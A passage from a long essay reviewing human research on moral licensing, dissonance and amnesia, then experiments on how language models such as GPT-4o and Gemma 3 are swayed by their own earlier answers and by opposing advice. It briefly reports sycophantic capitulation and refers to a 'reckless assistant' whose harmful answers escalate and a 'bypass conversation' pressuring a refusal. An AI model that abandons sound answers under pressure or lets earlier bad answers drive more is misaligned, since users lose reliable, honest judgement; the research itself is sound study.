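Moral licensing seemed better established before researchers tried to replicate some of its well-known experiments. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31, though published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones. Ferguson and colleagues report that a 3,286-person replication of Monin and Miller's experiment found licensing, but with a *d* of 0.15 instead of the original 0.87, and that replications of three other well-known experiments failed. In one of the failed replications,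 people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity than the control group.

Experiments that ask participants to write about themselves using words for moral traits, such as "fair" and "generous", have produced conflicting results. In one experiment participants then gave less to charity, in another they behaved more generously, and in a third the task made no difference.

Earlier reviews had included only studies in which researchers expected licensing. Ferguson and colleagues also included studies in which researchers expected consistency, for a total of 217 results from 31,242 people. On average, a good act had almost no effect (0.04 towards licensing), but the results differed greatly.

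| First act | Later opportunity | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a small request for help | Grant a larger request | 0.44 towards consistency |
| Any other good act | Do something good | About zero |
| A good act | Do something bad | 0.25 towards licensing |
| A bad act | Do something good | 0.27 towards making up for it |

The licensing figure in the third row may be too high. One correction for missing studies reduced it to −0.04, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.18. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating corrected figures as exact, but they expect the true effect to be smaller than 0.25.

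Another review suggests that licensing has more to do with reputation than with people's own view of themselves. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments and compared those where someone could see what participants did with those where nobody could. After correction for missing studies, the effect was 0.51 when people were observed and −0.01 when they were not. People may relax once others have seen them behave well, which would explain why licensing often fails to appear in online experiments. The experiments probably differed in other ways too, so a better test would randomly assign people to be observed or not.

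If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is only a minor threat to private values. But licensing complicates Cialdini's claim that public commitments are especially binding, because people could find it easier to lapse later if an audience has already seen them do good.

### Proposals for when consistency wins

The lecture slides *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) list several suggestions for when consistency should occur and when licensing should. Consistency is supposed to follow when people think about the traits behind their act, when the act was long ago, when it required a sacrifice, or when they see it as a sign of commitment to a value. Licensing is supposed to follow when people think about the details of the act, when it was recent, when it required no sacrifice, or when they see it as progress towards a goal they can now set aside. Donnelly describes the matter as "not well-understood".

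Daniel Effron and Paul Conway tried to unite these suggestions in 2015. They proposed that people act consistently when something brings their moral identity to mind, and license themselves when they think only about the act. This would link the research to Oyserman's. But when Ferguson and colleagues sorted the experiments in this way, neither group showed a reliable effect, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. People were more consistent when the first act was real rather than imagined, and when the two acts were of the same kind, but both differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for the foot-in-the-door studies and for whether the later act was good or bad.

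Something about foot-in-the-door experiments therefore produces consistency that other good acts do not. Ferguson and colleagues suggest the reason may be that both requests are for help, or that the second is for more help than the first. Neither suggestion has much to do with values in general. An environmentalist who recycles is not simply granting a series of increasingly large requests, and the average effect of good acts outside these experiments gives no reason to expect that recycling will make her do more for the environment later.

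Doing something bad doesn't seem to reliably lead to more bad behaviour either. Ferguson and colleagues found no conditions under which it did, in 132 results from 14,443 people. People tended to make up for a bad act when they had a chance to do good. In the earlier example of the reckless assistant, by contrast, each bad answer made the next one more likely. Researchers who test language models should therefore check whether an earlier answer makes similar answers less likely, not only whether it makes them more likely.

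## Studies of people who cannot remember what they did

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, participants could remember what they had done, so the results can't show whether the pressure to stay consistent depends on memory. Studying people with amnesia tests this more directly. If a past choice influences people only when they remember it, the influence should disappear in someone who forgets the choice within minutes.

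### Twelve patients and a stack of art prints

In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested 12 patients who could form few or no new memories that they could consciously recall. Six had damage in and around the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for episodic memory, and six had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients had an average IQ of 99, but they averaged 59 on a test of delayed recall on which the average person scores 100.

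Each patient ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. After a few minutes of naming cities, the patient pointed to whichever of two pairs of prints he or she would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained those ranked 6th and 12th. After naming more cities, the patient ranked all 15 prints again. Twelve healthy people of similar age did the same.

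The chosen prints rose 2.33 places relative to the rejected ones among the patients and 1.98 places among the healthy people. When participants recognised a print from the choice, the healthy group correctly recalled whether they had chosen or rejected it 91% of the time, while the patients did so 44% of the time, no better than chance. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that choices change preferences fairly automatically, and that the new preference can outlast any memory of the reason for it.

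As a comparison, the amnesia experiment included a second set of prints that everyone ranked twice without making a choice, and the rankings of those prints barely moved. But this doesn't rule out the free-choice artifact, because false spread appears only when the experimenter sorts items by what the person chose. When Chen and Risen's students chose between prints ranked 7th and 9th, the artifact alone produced a spread of about one to two places. The two pairs in the amnesia experiment also had average ranks of 7 and 9, so the artifact could account for much of the patients' spread of 2.33 places.

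It is hard to say how much false spread there is. According to *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, patients with hippocampal damage choose more randomly than healthy people. This would reduce false spread, but if the patients' rankings were also more erratic, that would increase it.

Lieberman and colleagues mention another possibility, that the patients changed their minds at the moment of choosing, while they still had the choice in mind. In that case, people would need to be aware of the choice for a few seconds but wouldn't need to remember it later.

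### Remembered and forgotten holidays

Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, controlled for the artifact and tested what people remembered. Participants rated 120 holiday destinations from 1 to 8, chose between pairs of similarly rated ones, and then rated all 120 again. For other pairs, they chose only after both ratings, as in Chen and Risen's control order.

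In the first experiment, 24 people saw a reminder such as "you rejected it" beside each destination during the second rating, and 24 others saw none. The spread was larger than in the control order by 0.64 points with reminders and 0.25 points without. In the group without reminders, this extra spread appeared only for choices that people remembered in a surprise test at the end. The earlier brain-imaging experiment by Izuma's group used the same kind of reminder, so its result probably overstates the effect without reminders.

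Because the reminders changed what information people had, they are better evidence of cause than a memory test alone. But they also made it easy for people to give a consistent rating just to look consistent, even though the experimenters had asked them to ignore the labels.

In a second experiment, with 36 people, researchers tried to interfere with memory. After half of the choices, participants had to watch a series of letters for repetitions, which reduced the share of choices they remembered from 44% to 32%. The extra spread did not shrink detectably. This is only weak evidence against a role for memory, because even if the effect existed only for remembered choices, the average effect would have fallen by only about a quarter, which would be easy to miss with so few participants. When the researchers instead compared remembered and forgotten choices, the extra spread was clear for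 the remembered ones and not statistically significant for the forgotten ones.

### Scanners, electrodes and a second group of patients

Chammat and colleagues, from the same Paris group, then scanned the brains of 20 healthy young adults during the task to look for signs that people were recalling their choices while rating the destinations again. As before, the spread was larger than in the control order only for remembered choices. During the second rating, the left hippocampus was more active for destinations that people had already chosen between than for those in the control order, but only if they remembered the choice. The first rating showed no such difference.

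Brain scans are too slow to show whether this activity came before or after the person settled on a rating. The researchers therefore gave the task to six people with epilepsy who already had electrodes near the left hippocampus for medical reasons. They examined signals from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after a destination appeared, before the patients usually responded. Six of the 35 electrodes showed the same pattern at or near statistical significance, all of them in the four patients whose ratings also showed the effect. That fits the theory, but if four of six patients have such signals, they will be those same four by chance one time in 15.

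The third experiment tested 12 people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, in which memory is much worse than normal for the person's age but other abilities are largely intact, and 12 healthy people of similar age. The patients' ratings spread far apart after they chose, much as in the 2001 experiment. But the spread was no larger than in the control order, so it was not evidence that choosing had changed what they liked.

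For choices the patients had forgotten, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 4.4, meaning the data were 4.4 times as likely if choosing had no effect as if it had an effect of a size the researchers have to assume. Someone who began by thinking these equally likely should now be about 81% confident that there was no effect. This is moderate evidence, and 12 patients are too few to rule out a small effect.

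### How many remembered choices were guesses

The finding that preferences changed for remembered choices is harder to interpret in the patients. Chammat and colleagues counted a choice as remembered if the person correctly labelled one destination as chosen and the other as rejected. Someone who remembers nothing will do this 25% of the time by guessing, and the patients did it 26.8% of the time. If people either remember a choice fully or guess at random, one can estimate how many of the "remembered" choices were lucky guesses.

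| Group | Choices counted as remembered | Estimated share of all choices truly remembered | Estimated share of "remembered" choices that were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults in the scanner | 45.7% | 28% | 40% |
| Older healthy people | 36.3% | 15% | 58% |
| People with electrodes | 31.6% | 9% | 72% |
| People with memory impairment | 26.8% | 2% | 91% |

The guesses may not have been random either. Suppose a woman chooses Rome over Athens and then forgets her choice. If she happens to rate Rome higher the next time, she will probably guess that she chose it, and the experimenters will record a remembered choice with a positive spread. If she happens to rate Athens higher, she will probably guess Athens, and they will record a forgotten choice with a negative spread. Memory would then seem to cause the preference change even though it had played no part.

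The control order removes this problem only if people guess equally often in both orders. They probably guess less often in the control order, because they make those choices just before the memory test and should remember them better.

Salti and colleagues considered guessing as an explanation and argued against it because ratings had changed by about the same amount, up or down, for remembered and forgotten destinations. But that comparison ignores the direction of the change, and a one-point rise in Rome's rating would lead the woman to the opposite guess from a one-point fall.

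In the later study, Chammat and colleagues also asked people whether they were sure of each answer, and counted a choice as remembered only if the person was both correct and sure. The pattern held in patients and healthy people. The added question is an improvement, though someone who now strongly prefers Rome may also feel surer that she chose it.

The finding about forgotten choices is less vulnerable, because under the stricter rule most lucky guesses count as forgotten. So the evidence that these patients' preferences did not change when they forgot their choices is better than the evidence that remembering caused the change in everyone else. But these patients had milder amnesia than Lieberman's, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2001 experiment on patients like his with the proper control.

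### Smells, children and monkeys

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, in which 35 students chose between similarly pleasant odours. Their ratings of the chosen and rejected odours moved apart even when they had forgotten the choice, and were still apart a week later. This design is open to the artifact, a limitation noted in the paper.

Another of its experiments avoids the problem. Before each of 20 smells, 23 participants decided whether to pay five Swiss francs for it, and they had to pay for exactly half. They didn't know which smell was coming, so their decisions couldn't reflect which smells they liked. They later rated the unpleasant smells they had paid for as less unpleasant than the ones they had smelled for free, and a difference remained a week later. When asked which smells they had paid for, they were right 49% of the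 time, about what guessing would produce.

This is difficult to reconcile with the Paris results. One possible explanation is that people judged the smell more kindly while they were smelling it, with the payment fresh in mind, and then kept the new opinion. But the experiment is small, and its report contains an error. The researchers write that the effect did not differ between the first day and a week later, yet the statistic they give for that comparison is highly significant. They also couldn't compare remembered and forgotten payments, because too few of the correct answers were likely to be real memories.

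Experiments by Louisa Egan and colleagues with young children and capuchin monkeys are sometimes cited as evidence that preference change doesn't require episodic memory. Chammat and colleagues object that in a later version the children's second choice was also blind, so it couldn't reveal a preference, and that the monkeys made ten further choices that could have influenced one another. A simpler objection is that a young child can remember which sticker she picked a moment ago, and a monkey may remember which treat it took, so these experiments don't remove memory the way amnesia does.

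### Making a preference and keeping it

Later studies have mostly supported some link with memory, but their results differ on what role memory plays. The Paris group found the same pattern in Hagège, Chammat and colleagues (2018), *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance*. After making their choices, participants spent three minutes in front of a screen showing invented quotations attributed to famous thinkers. Some quotations praised consistency, some praised inconsistency ("Intelligence stems from contradiction", supposedly by Socrates), and some were about music and poetry. Among the 22 people who saw praise of inconsistency, the spread was no larger for remembered choices than for forgotten ones.

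If three minutes of quotations can remove the effect, it is probably not automatic. But the researchers couldn't compare this result with the control order, because people made the control choices after seeing the quotations. Quotations praising consistency did not have the opposite effect. People who remembered them well showed a smaller spread, and Hagège and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to be consistent with their first ratings instead of their choices. That may be true, but the theory could then explain a change in either direction.

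Voigt (2022), in *Where do our preferences come from?*, argues that preferences change while people are still deciding, whereas the Paris group thinks they change when people rate the items again. In her group's scanning study, brain activity during difficult choices predicted later changes in ratings, as did the time people spent looking at each item. The changes in preference lasted until the second rating only if people remembered the choice. On this account, people need memory to keep the new preference but not to form it.

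Choosing might also improve both liking and memory, without either causing the other. *A common mechanism underlying choice's influence on preference and memory* (DuBrow, Eberts and Murty, 2019) combined data from 54 people who picked one of two Japanese characters to uncover a picture. The more often people freely picked a character, the more they came to like it. When the experimenters told them which to pick, the opposite happened. People whose liking rose more with free choice also tended to remember more of the pictures the next day, although the relationship was weak and did not appear for individual pictures.

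The hippocampus may contribute even when a person doesn't consciously remember the choice, because it also stores associations between things. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* (Biderman and Shohamy, 2021) reports five experiments with 612 people. When the option a person had chosen turned out well, they tended to value the rejected one less. This tendency was related to how well people remembered which options had appeared together, which is not quite the same as remembering their own decision.

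These studies all measure how much people like things. Chammat and colleagues note that researchers still need to study directly what role episodic memory plays in other dissonance experiments, including induced compliance. Suppose an amnesic patient writes an essay in favour of higher fees and forgets it within the hour. If self-persuasion explains the essay effect, she might still have a milder view of higher fees because some of the arguments seem familiar or convincing. An experiment could test this by comparing patients like her with others who wrote about something neutral.

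### Knowing one's character without remembering one's past

Amnesia can destroy a person's memories of events while leaving her knowledge of her own character largely intact. Psychologists usually test this by asking patients how well words such as "stubborn" or "friendly" describe them, then comparing their answers with those of relatives. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews several cases.

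After a head injury, a student known as W.J. temporarily lost her memories of her first six months at university. Stanley Klein and colleagues asked her to rate her personality while she was amnesic and again after she recovered. Her two descriptions of herself at university agreed, and they did not simply describe what she had been like at school. But she had gained this self-knowledge before the injury, so her case shows only that it can survive the loss of the memories.

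K.C. permanently lost all his episodic memories in a motorcycle accident in 1981, which also changed his personality. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as a former thrill-seeker and extrovert who became tranquil and reserved. More than ten years later, Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own personality. His answers matched his mother's description of him as he was then, not as he had been before the accident. He seemed to have learned about his new personality even though he could not recall anything he had done since the accident.

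*Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes this to K.C.'s semantic memory, his store of general knowledge, which the accident had mostly spared. By contrast, K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, had lost much of her ability to learn new facts as well as her memory for events. She still described her personality as it had been before the illness, although it had since changed.

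D.B., who lost his memory after a cardiac arrest, couldn't recall any event from his life, and his general knowledge was somewhat damaged. He and his daughter still agreed when they described his character, but they didn't agree when they described hers. Klein's group concluded that knowledge of one's own traits may be separate from other general knowledge and unusually resistant to brain damage.

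Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such patients may be able to describe their traits accurately without any stored knowledge of them. A man who wants to know whether he is independent can imagine facing a difficult problem and notice whether he feels inclined to ask for help. If patients do this, their answers would be accurate because their dispositions had survived, not because they had learned anything about them. The best test would be to question people soon after their personality changed, before they could learn about the change, but Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

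These are single cases, and their results differ. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, describe S.G., who had lost memories of his past and was less certain than other people about his own traits. So losing such memories may weaken self-knowledge in some people without destroying it.

### Patience, moral judgement and what relatives notice

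Some of the dispositions behind people's choices survive amnesia, as well as their ability to describe their own character. Donna Kwan, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported in 2013 that people with episodic amnesia were about as willing as others to give up a smaller sum of money now for a larger one later. These patients had difficulty imagining their own future as well as recalling their past, so one might have expected them to prefer the immediate money.

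The evidence on moral judgement is more mixed. In *Moral Judgment in Episodic Amnesia* (2016), Carl Craver and colleagues found that amnesic people could still judge moral dilemmas, and that vividly imagining a dilemma influenced their answers as it does other people's. But Cornelia McCormick and colleagues reported the same year that patients with hippocampal damage were more reluctant than healthy people to accept harming one person to save several. Both studies were small, and even if hippocampal damage does change some judgements, it did not make McCormick's patients indifferent to causing harm.

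For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often changes social behaviour early on) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement). They asked about the patient's symptoms and whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral character most strongly predicted whether relatives felt that the patient had become someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity.

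The survey measured how patients seemed to their families, and relatives may care more about kindness than about memory. But the finding would be surprising if forgetting one's past usually led to obvious changes in moral character, because relatives would then tend to report memory loss and moral change together.

### Which stabilisers need a remembered act

The claim that human values depend on remembered acts therefore seems too strong. People with amnesia can keep their patience, much of their moral judgement and a fairly accurate view of their own character, much as a language model keeps its weights when a conversation ends. Past behaviour may still have shaped these traits, as when years of telling the truth form a habit of honesty.

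Remembering a choice probably matters for the small changes in liking that follow it, at least for holiday destinations, but the experiment with smells is an exception. Remembering should also matter when someone keeps a promise because she made it, although a reminder from someone else could take the place of memory. Nobody has yet done the experiment that would show whether people need to remember writing an essay or doing a small favour to be influenced by it.

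None of the patients' cases shows that a forgotten act later strengthened a value. K.C. may have stayed reserved because of his injury, his surroundings or his habits, and nobody followed him to find out whether acting reserved made him more reserved.

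## Experiments on how models respond to their own earlier answers

Researchers can hide a language model's earlier answer from it, whereas a similar experiment in people would require amnesia, which is rare. They can also run the same conversation hundreds of times with one change. Most of the models tested have since been superseded, and none were among the leading models of late 2026.

### Essays for and against Putin

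In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues adapted the induced-compliance experiment for GPT-4o. They chose Vladimir Putin as the topic because GPT-4o must have learned a lot about him in training, so one essay should hardly change its opinion of him.

Their first study consisted of 150 conversations in October 2024, with ChatGPT's memory feature turned off. They asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words that supported Putin in 50 conversations, opposed him in another 50, and discussed the normal distribution (the bell curve) in the last 50. They told the model it was free to choose a side, but that they already had several essays on one side and needed more on the other. They then announced an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, telling it not to base them on the essay. GPT-4o rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic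 policies and his vision on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next.

The ratings were much more favourable after an essay supporting Putin (*d* = 2.16) and much less favourable after an essay opposing him (*d* = 1.80) than after the conversations about the normal distribution.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half of the conversations used the same wording as before. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular essay and added that they insisted.

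| Ratings compared | *d* when told to write the essay | *d* when told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin vs unrelated essay | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Essay against Putin vs unrelated essay | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| Essay for Putin vs essay against him | 3.23 | 4.18 |

These numbers are not directly comparable to the much smaller *d* of 0.26 that an essay produced in the 39-laboratory replication with students, because *d* depends on the spread of scores. The spread among students reflects how much people disagree, whereas here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt again. If an essay shifted ratings by half a point in both cases, and the standard deviation were 2 points for the students and 0.25 for the model, *d* would be 0.25 for the students and 2 for the model.

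Most of the gap between the groups that wrote for and against Putin also appeared when GPT-4o had no choice. In the second study, their ratings ended up 1.76 standard deviations (of all the study's ratings) apart when GPT-4o had to write the essay, about three-quarters of the 2.32 when it could supposedly choose.

*Kernels of Selfhood* accepts that nearby text may explain this part. A six-hundred-word essay praising Putin could make further praise more likely. But the researchers argue that this effect should be the same with or without a choice. They take the extra quarter as a sign that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious or feels any discomfort.

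They also tested whether choice had an effect only because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it could choose. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were about him, and adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect.

### Other explanations for the choice effect

The two prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The no-choice prompt required one kind of essay without giving a reason. The choice prompt asked for an essay arguing that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader" and explained which kind was in short supply. Any of these differences might have affected the later ratings. A fairer test would use many wordings for each condition and check whether choice still affected the ratings on average.

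Even if choice itself caused the effect, the effect might not require anything like a self. The model may have treated a freely chosen essay as better evidence of the writer's opinion, as in Bem's theory.

GPT-4o could also have been imitating the published experiments in its training text, most of which report that choice matters. The prompt even used their typical wording. If GPT-4o had picked up the effect from how people actually behave, it's odd that it appeared so clearly in the model and not in the nearly 4,000 students of the 39-laboratory replication. A model that had learned from textbooks could easily show an effect that the textbooks exaggerate. (Eddie Harmon-Jones, who criticised the replication, is one of the researchers behind the GPT-4o study, and doesn't accept that the human effect is in doubt.)

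But imitation can't be the whole explanation either. According to the same textbooks, people who have no choice should hardly change their minds, yet GPT-4o changed its ratings a great deal even without a choice. The most likely explanation is probably that nearby text had a large effect and the choice wording had a smaller one, whose cause nobody has established.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times. In some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write one, and the ratings still shifted towards the essay's position. They also object to treating "the context window" as a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context, and small changes in wording can have large and strange effects on its output.

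The experiments by Cummins et al. show that GPT-4o didn't need to write the essay to be influenced by it. But they didn't vary whether GPT-4o was given a choice, so they didn't test the effect of choice, which is smaller and more interesting. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that their new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

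### Simulated people with a theory built in

If language models have learned the human tendency to stay consistent from text, a simulated participant in a dissonance experiment might show it without special instructions. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Jayd Matyas and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. They gave each simulated person a personality and a set of memories, and asked the model what that person would do next.

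Some of these simulated people had a theory of attitude change built in as a series of steps, while a plain version had no such steps. In Festinger's version, the model listed the person's current attitudes and beliefs, checked them for contradictions with her behaviour, generated three ways to resolve any that mattered, and stored the most plausible one as a new thought. Aronson's version did the same, but only for contradictions that threatened the person's view of herself as moral or competent. Bem's version skipped the search for contradictions. Instead, the model described what kind of person she was, what kind of situation she was in, and what such a person would do there.

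All of them went through versions of three classic experiments. The first was Brehm's choice between household goods, and the second was Festinger and Carlsmith's dull task, with payments of $5 and $200. In the third, participants expected to have to eat a dead earthworm, but after a ten-minute wait the experimenter unexpectedly let them measure it instead. The people with a theory built in reproduced the original results in all three experiments, and the plain ones reproduced none of them.

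In the choice between goods, for example, ratings of the chosen item after a difficult choice rose by 1.18 points in Festinger's version, 1.55 in Aronson's and 1.45 in Bem's. In the plain version they rose by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.14, so the true change could easily have been zero. The experiment did not control for the free-choice artifact, but the choice in the plain version was similar and ratings barely changed, which suggests that the artifact was small here.

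The success of the other three versions is weak evidence about people, because the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the known results appeared. They also wrote some of the psychology into the instructions. In one example, a simulated participant called Priya has agreed to lie about the dull task for $5 and decides that this is a reasonable amount for a quick favour. The model chose this justification after a prompt told it that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it.

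The adjustments show how sensitive such simulations can be. At first, every participant began the day in the same place, such as a local café, but this clashed with some participants' personalities, and the model treated the clash as a source of dissonance. The researchers also tried to reproduce Steele's finding that affirming an important value reduces attitude change. Any value worked in Aronson's version, but in the other two the value had to help justify what the person was about to do, so the researchers chose the value for each participant.

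The plain version's failure is more informative, and at first it seems to conflict with the large shifts in GPT-4o. But both the models and the tasks were different. GPT-4o had just written or read hundreds of words about Putin, while Priya tells one person that a task was fun, and the software records in her memory that she agreed to do so. If the shifts come mainly from the content of nearby text, a long essay should have far more influence than a short lie. Gemma 2 was also writing about a character in the third person, so nothing in the text presented Priya's acts as the model's own.

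### One letter of evidence

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used answers that were just "a" or "b". This makes their experiment a much cleaner test than one that uses essays, because an essay's arguments and tone could influence even a reader who didn't write it. A single letter conveys almost nothing except that somebody chose it.

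The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a newer open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. In half of the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also described another language model that had answered the same question, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. This adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

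Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, because it was generating a new answer with some randomness.

Those two figures overstate the pressure somewhat. A model can't deliberately keep an answer it can't see, so some of the difference may only reflect whether Gemma 3 had the information it needed to repeat its answer. But its confidence also changed. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to "a" and "b", adjusted to match how often it was right. Without advice, Gemma 3's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the answer was hidden, but was about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer should have made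 no difference, because the model had produced it from a question and weights that it still had.

Further experiments ruled out some simple explanations:

- The model might have copied the visible answer without reading the question again. So the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers.
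- The model might trust anything in its context over what it learned in training. So they invented cities and put all their latitudes into the context too. Gemma 3 still changed its answer much less often when it could see it (17.2% against 33.2%).
- Any visible answer might have the same effect. So they told Gemma 3 that the first answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

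The last result is the best evidence in these studies for pressure to agree with one's *own* earlier answer. Good reasoning would produce the reverse, giving more weight to another model's answer, which is new information, than to the model's own answer, which adds nothing it couldn't work out again.

This result is compatible with Cummins and colleagues' finding that an essay from the user also shifted GPT-4o's ratings, if a model can be influenced both by what a text says and by whose it is. The essays had enough content to shift the ratings no matter who wrote them. The letters had almost no content, so their effect depended on whose answer they were.

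### Giving way to advice

Gemma 3 also changed its answer far too readily when the adviser disagreed. It did so 85.0% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden, and 39.2% of the time even when that answer was visible.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which advice should change a model's confidence. Suppose the model is 80% confident in "b", and an adviser with 70% accuracy says "a". Its confidence in "b" should fall by 17 points, to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3's confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would leave the model about 36% confident in "b", so it would switch. Supporting advice had about the right effect (1.1 times).

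The oddest result involved an adviser with 50% accuracy, which the prompt described as random chance. A sensible person would ignore this adviser, but when Gemma 3 couldn't see its first answer, it sided with the adviser more than half the time unless its confidence in that answer had been above about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. But simple sycophancy should make models overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and here they overreacted only to disagreement. The researchers conclude that there are two separate tendencies, to keep a visible answer and to overreact to contradiction. GPT-4o showed both. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its visible answers more often, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice well enough for them to tell.

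In the bypass conversation, then, the model's first "no" would push it to repeat that answer while the user's objection would push it to change, and which has more effect could depend on how confident the model was at the start. Self-consistency pressure of this strength would partly protect the model from giving in too easily without making it stubborn, but it would protect a wrong first answer just as well as a right one.

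A model's stated confidence seems to predict whether it will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, so it may not measure the same thing as these probabilities. A report of 90% confidence may mostly indicate that the model is likely to stick with its answer.

### Newer models and moral dilemmas

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested values rather than facts. They gave eight models, including several from the past year or so, 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They first measured each model's position on a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented the dilemma again with a false note that the model had previously answered with a different number. They counted the model as having adopted the false answer if it now gave that number a higher probability than its original favourite.

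When a model adopted a planted answer, the researchers showed it the dilemma again, along with the planted answer and an argument for the model's original view. In this second stage, they also included positions they had planted in other ways, such as by merely suggesting them.

| Model | Adopted a false "previous answer" | Still preferred a planted answer after the counterargument |
|---|---|---|
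| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 47% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 27% |

GPT-4o, the model in the Putin experiments, was among the most easily influenced, and its successor GPT-5.4 was the least. So results from GPT-4o probably exaggerate how much their own supposed past affects newer models. When Wang and Koch described the same positions as ones that "some people" found reasonable, GPT-4o adopted only 29% of them.

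Wang and Koch divide the models into older and newer ones, but age doesn't explain the pattern well. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out at about the same time as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adopted four times as many false answers. Phi-4, a fairly small model, is older than both and adopted very few. Differences in training seem a more likely explanation, though it is hard to tell from eight models which differences matter.

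The experiment put the false answer in the prompt as a claim about what the model had said, rather than inserting it in the model's own turn. The low numbers could therefore also mean either that GPT-5.4 has little tendency to agree with its past answers or that it discounts a prompt's claims about them. In the second case, it might still stick to an answer that appears under its own label. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with inserted answers to distinguish the two explanations.

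Wang and Koch interpret the last column as commitment, in which a model defends a position because it adopted that position a round earlier. Their procedure doesn't really support this. The counterargument came in a separate call that repeated the planted position but left out the answer the model had just given, so the model couldn't see that it had committed itself to anything. The planted sentence was still there and could have kept influencing the model without any commitment. The percentages also cover only the trials in which planting worked the first time, which probably include many dilemmas on which the model had no strong view.

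In their last study, a model gave its judgement and then read arguments from three copies of itself, each of which the researchers had assigned a position. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 gave way steadily as more copies disagreed with them. The five more capable models kept their first judgement when two of the three copies opposed it. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max even became more confident in that case than when all three copies agreed with them. This resembles the finding that a single ally helps people resist a majority. But every model gave a judgement before reading the arguments, so the study can't distinguish the effect of having already given a judgement from the effect of a preference that was firm to begin with.

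Earlier agreement can also make a model more likely to comply with later requests.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's earlier answers can also influence it when it has no position to defend. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of very easy sums. The context contained a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to the running total and state the new total.

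Nearly all the models got the first sum right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99% accurate at every turn would have a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). So accuracy per turn was falling as the conversation went on.

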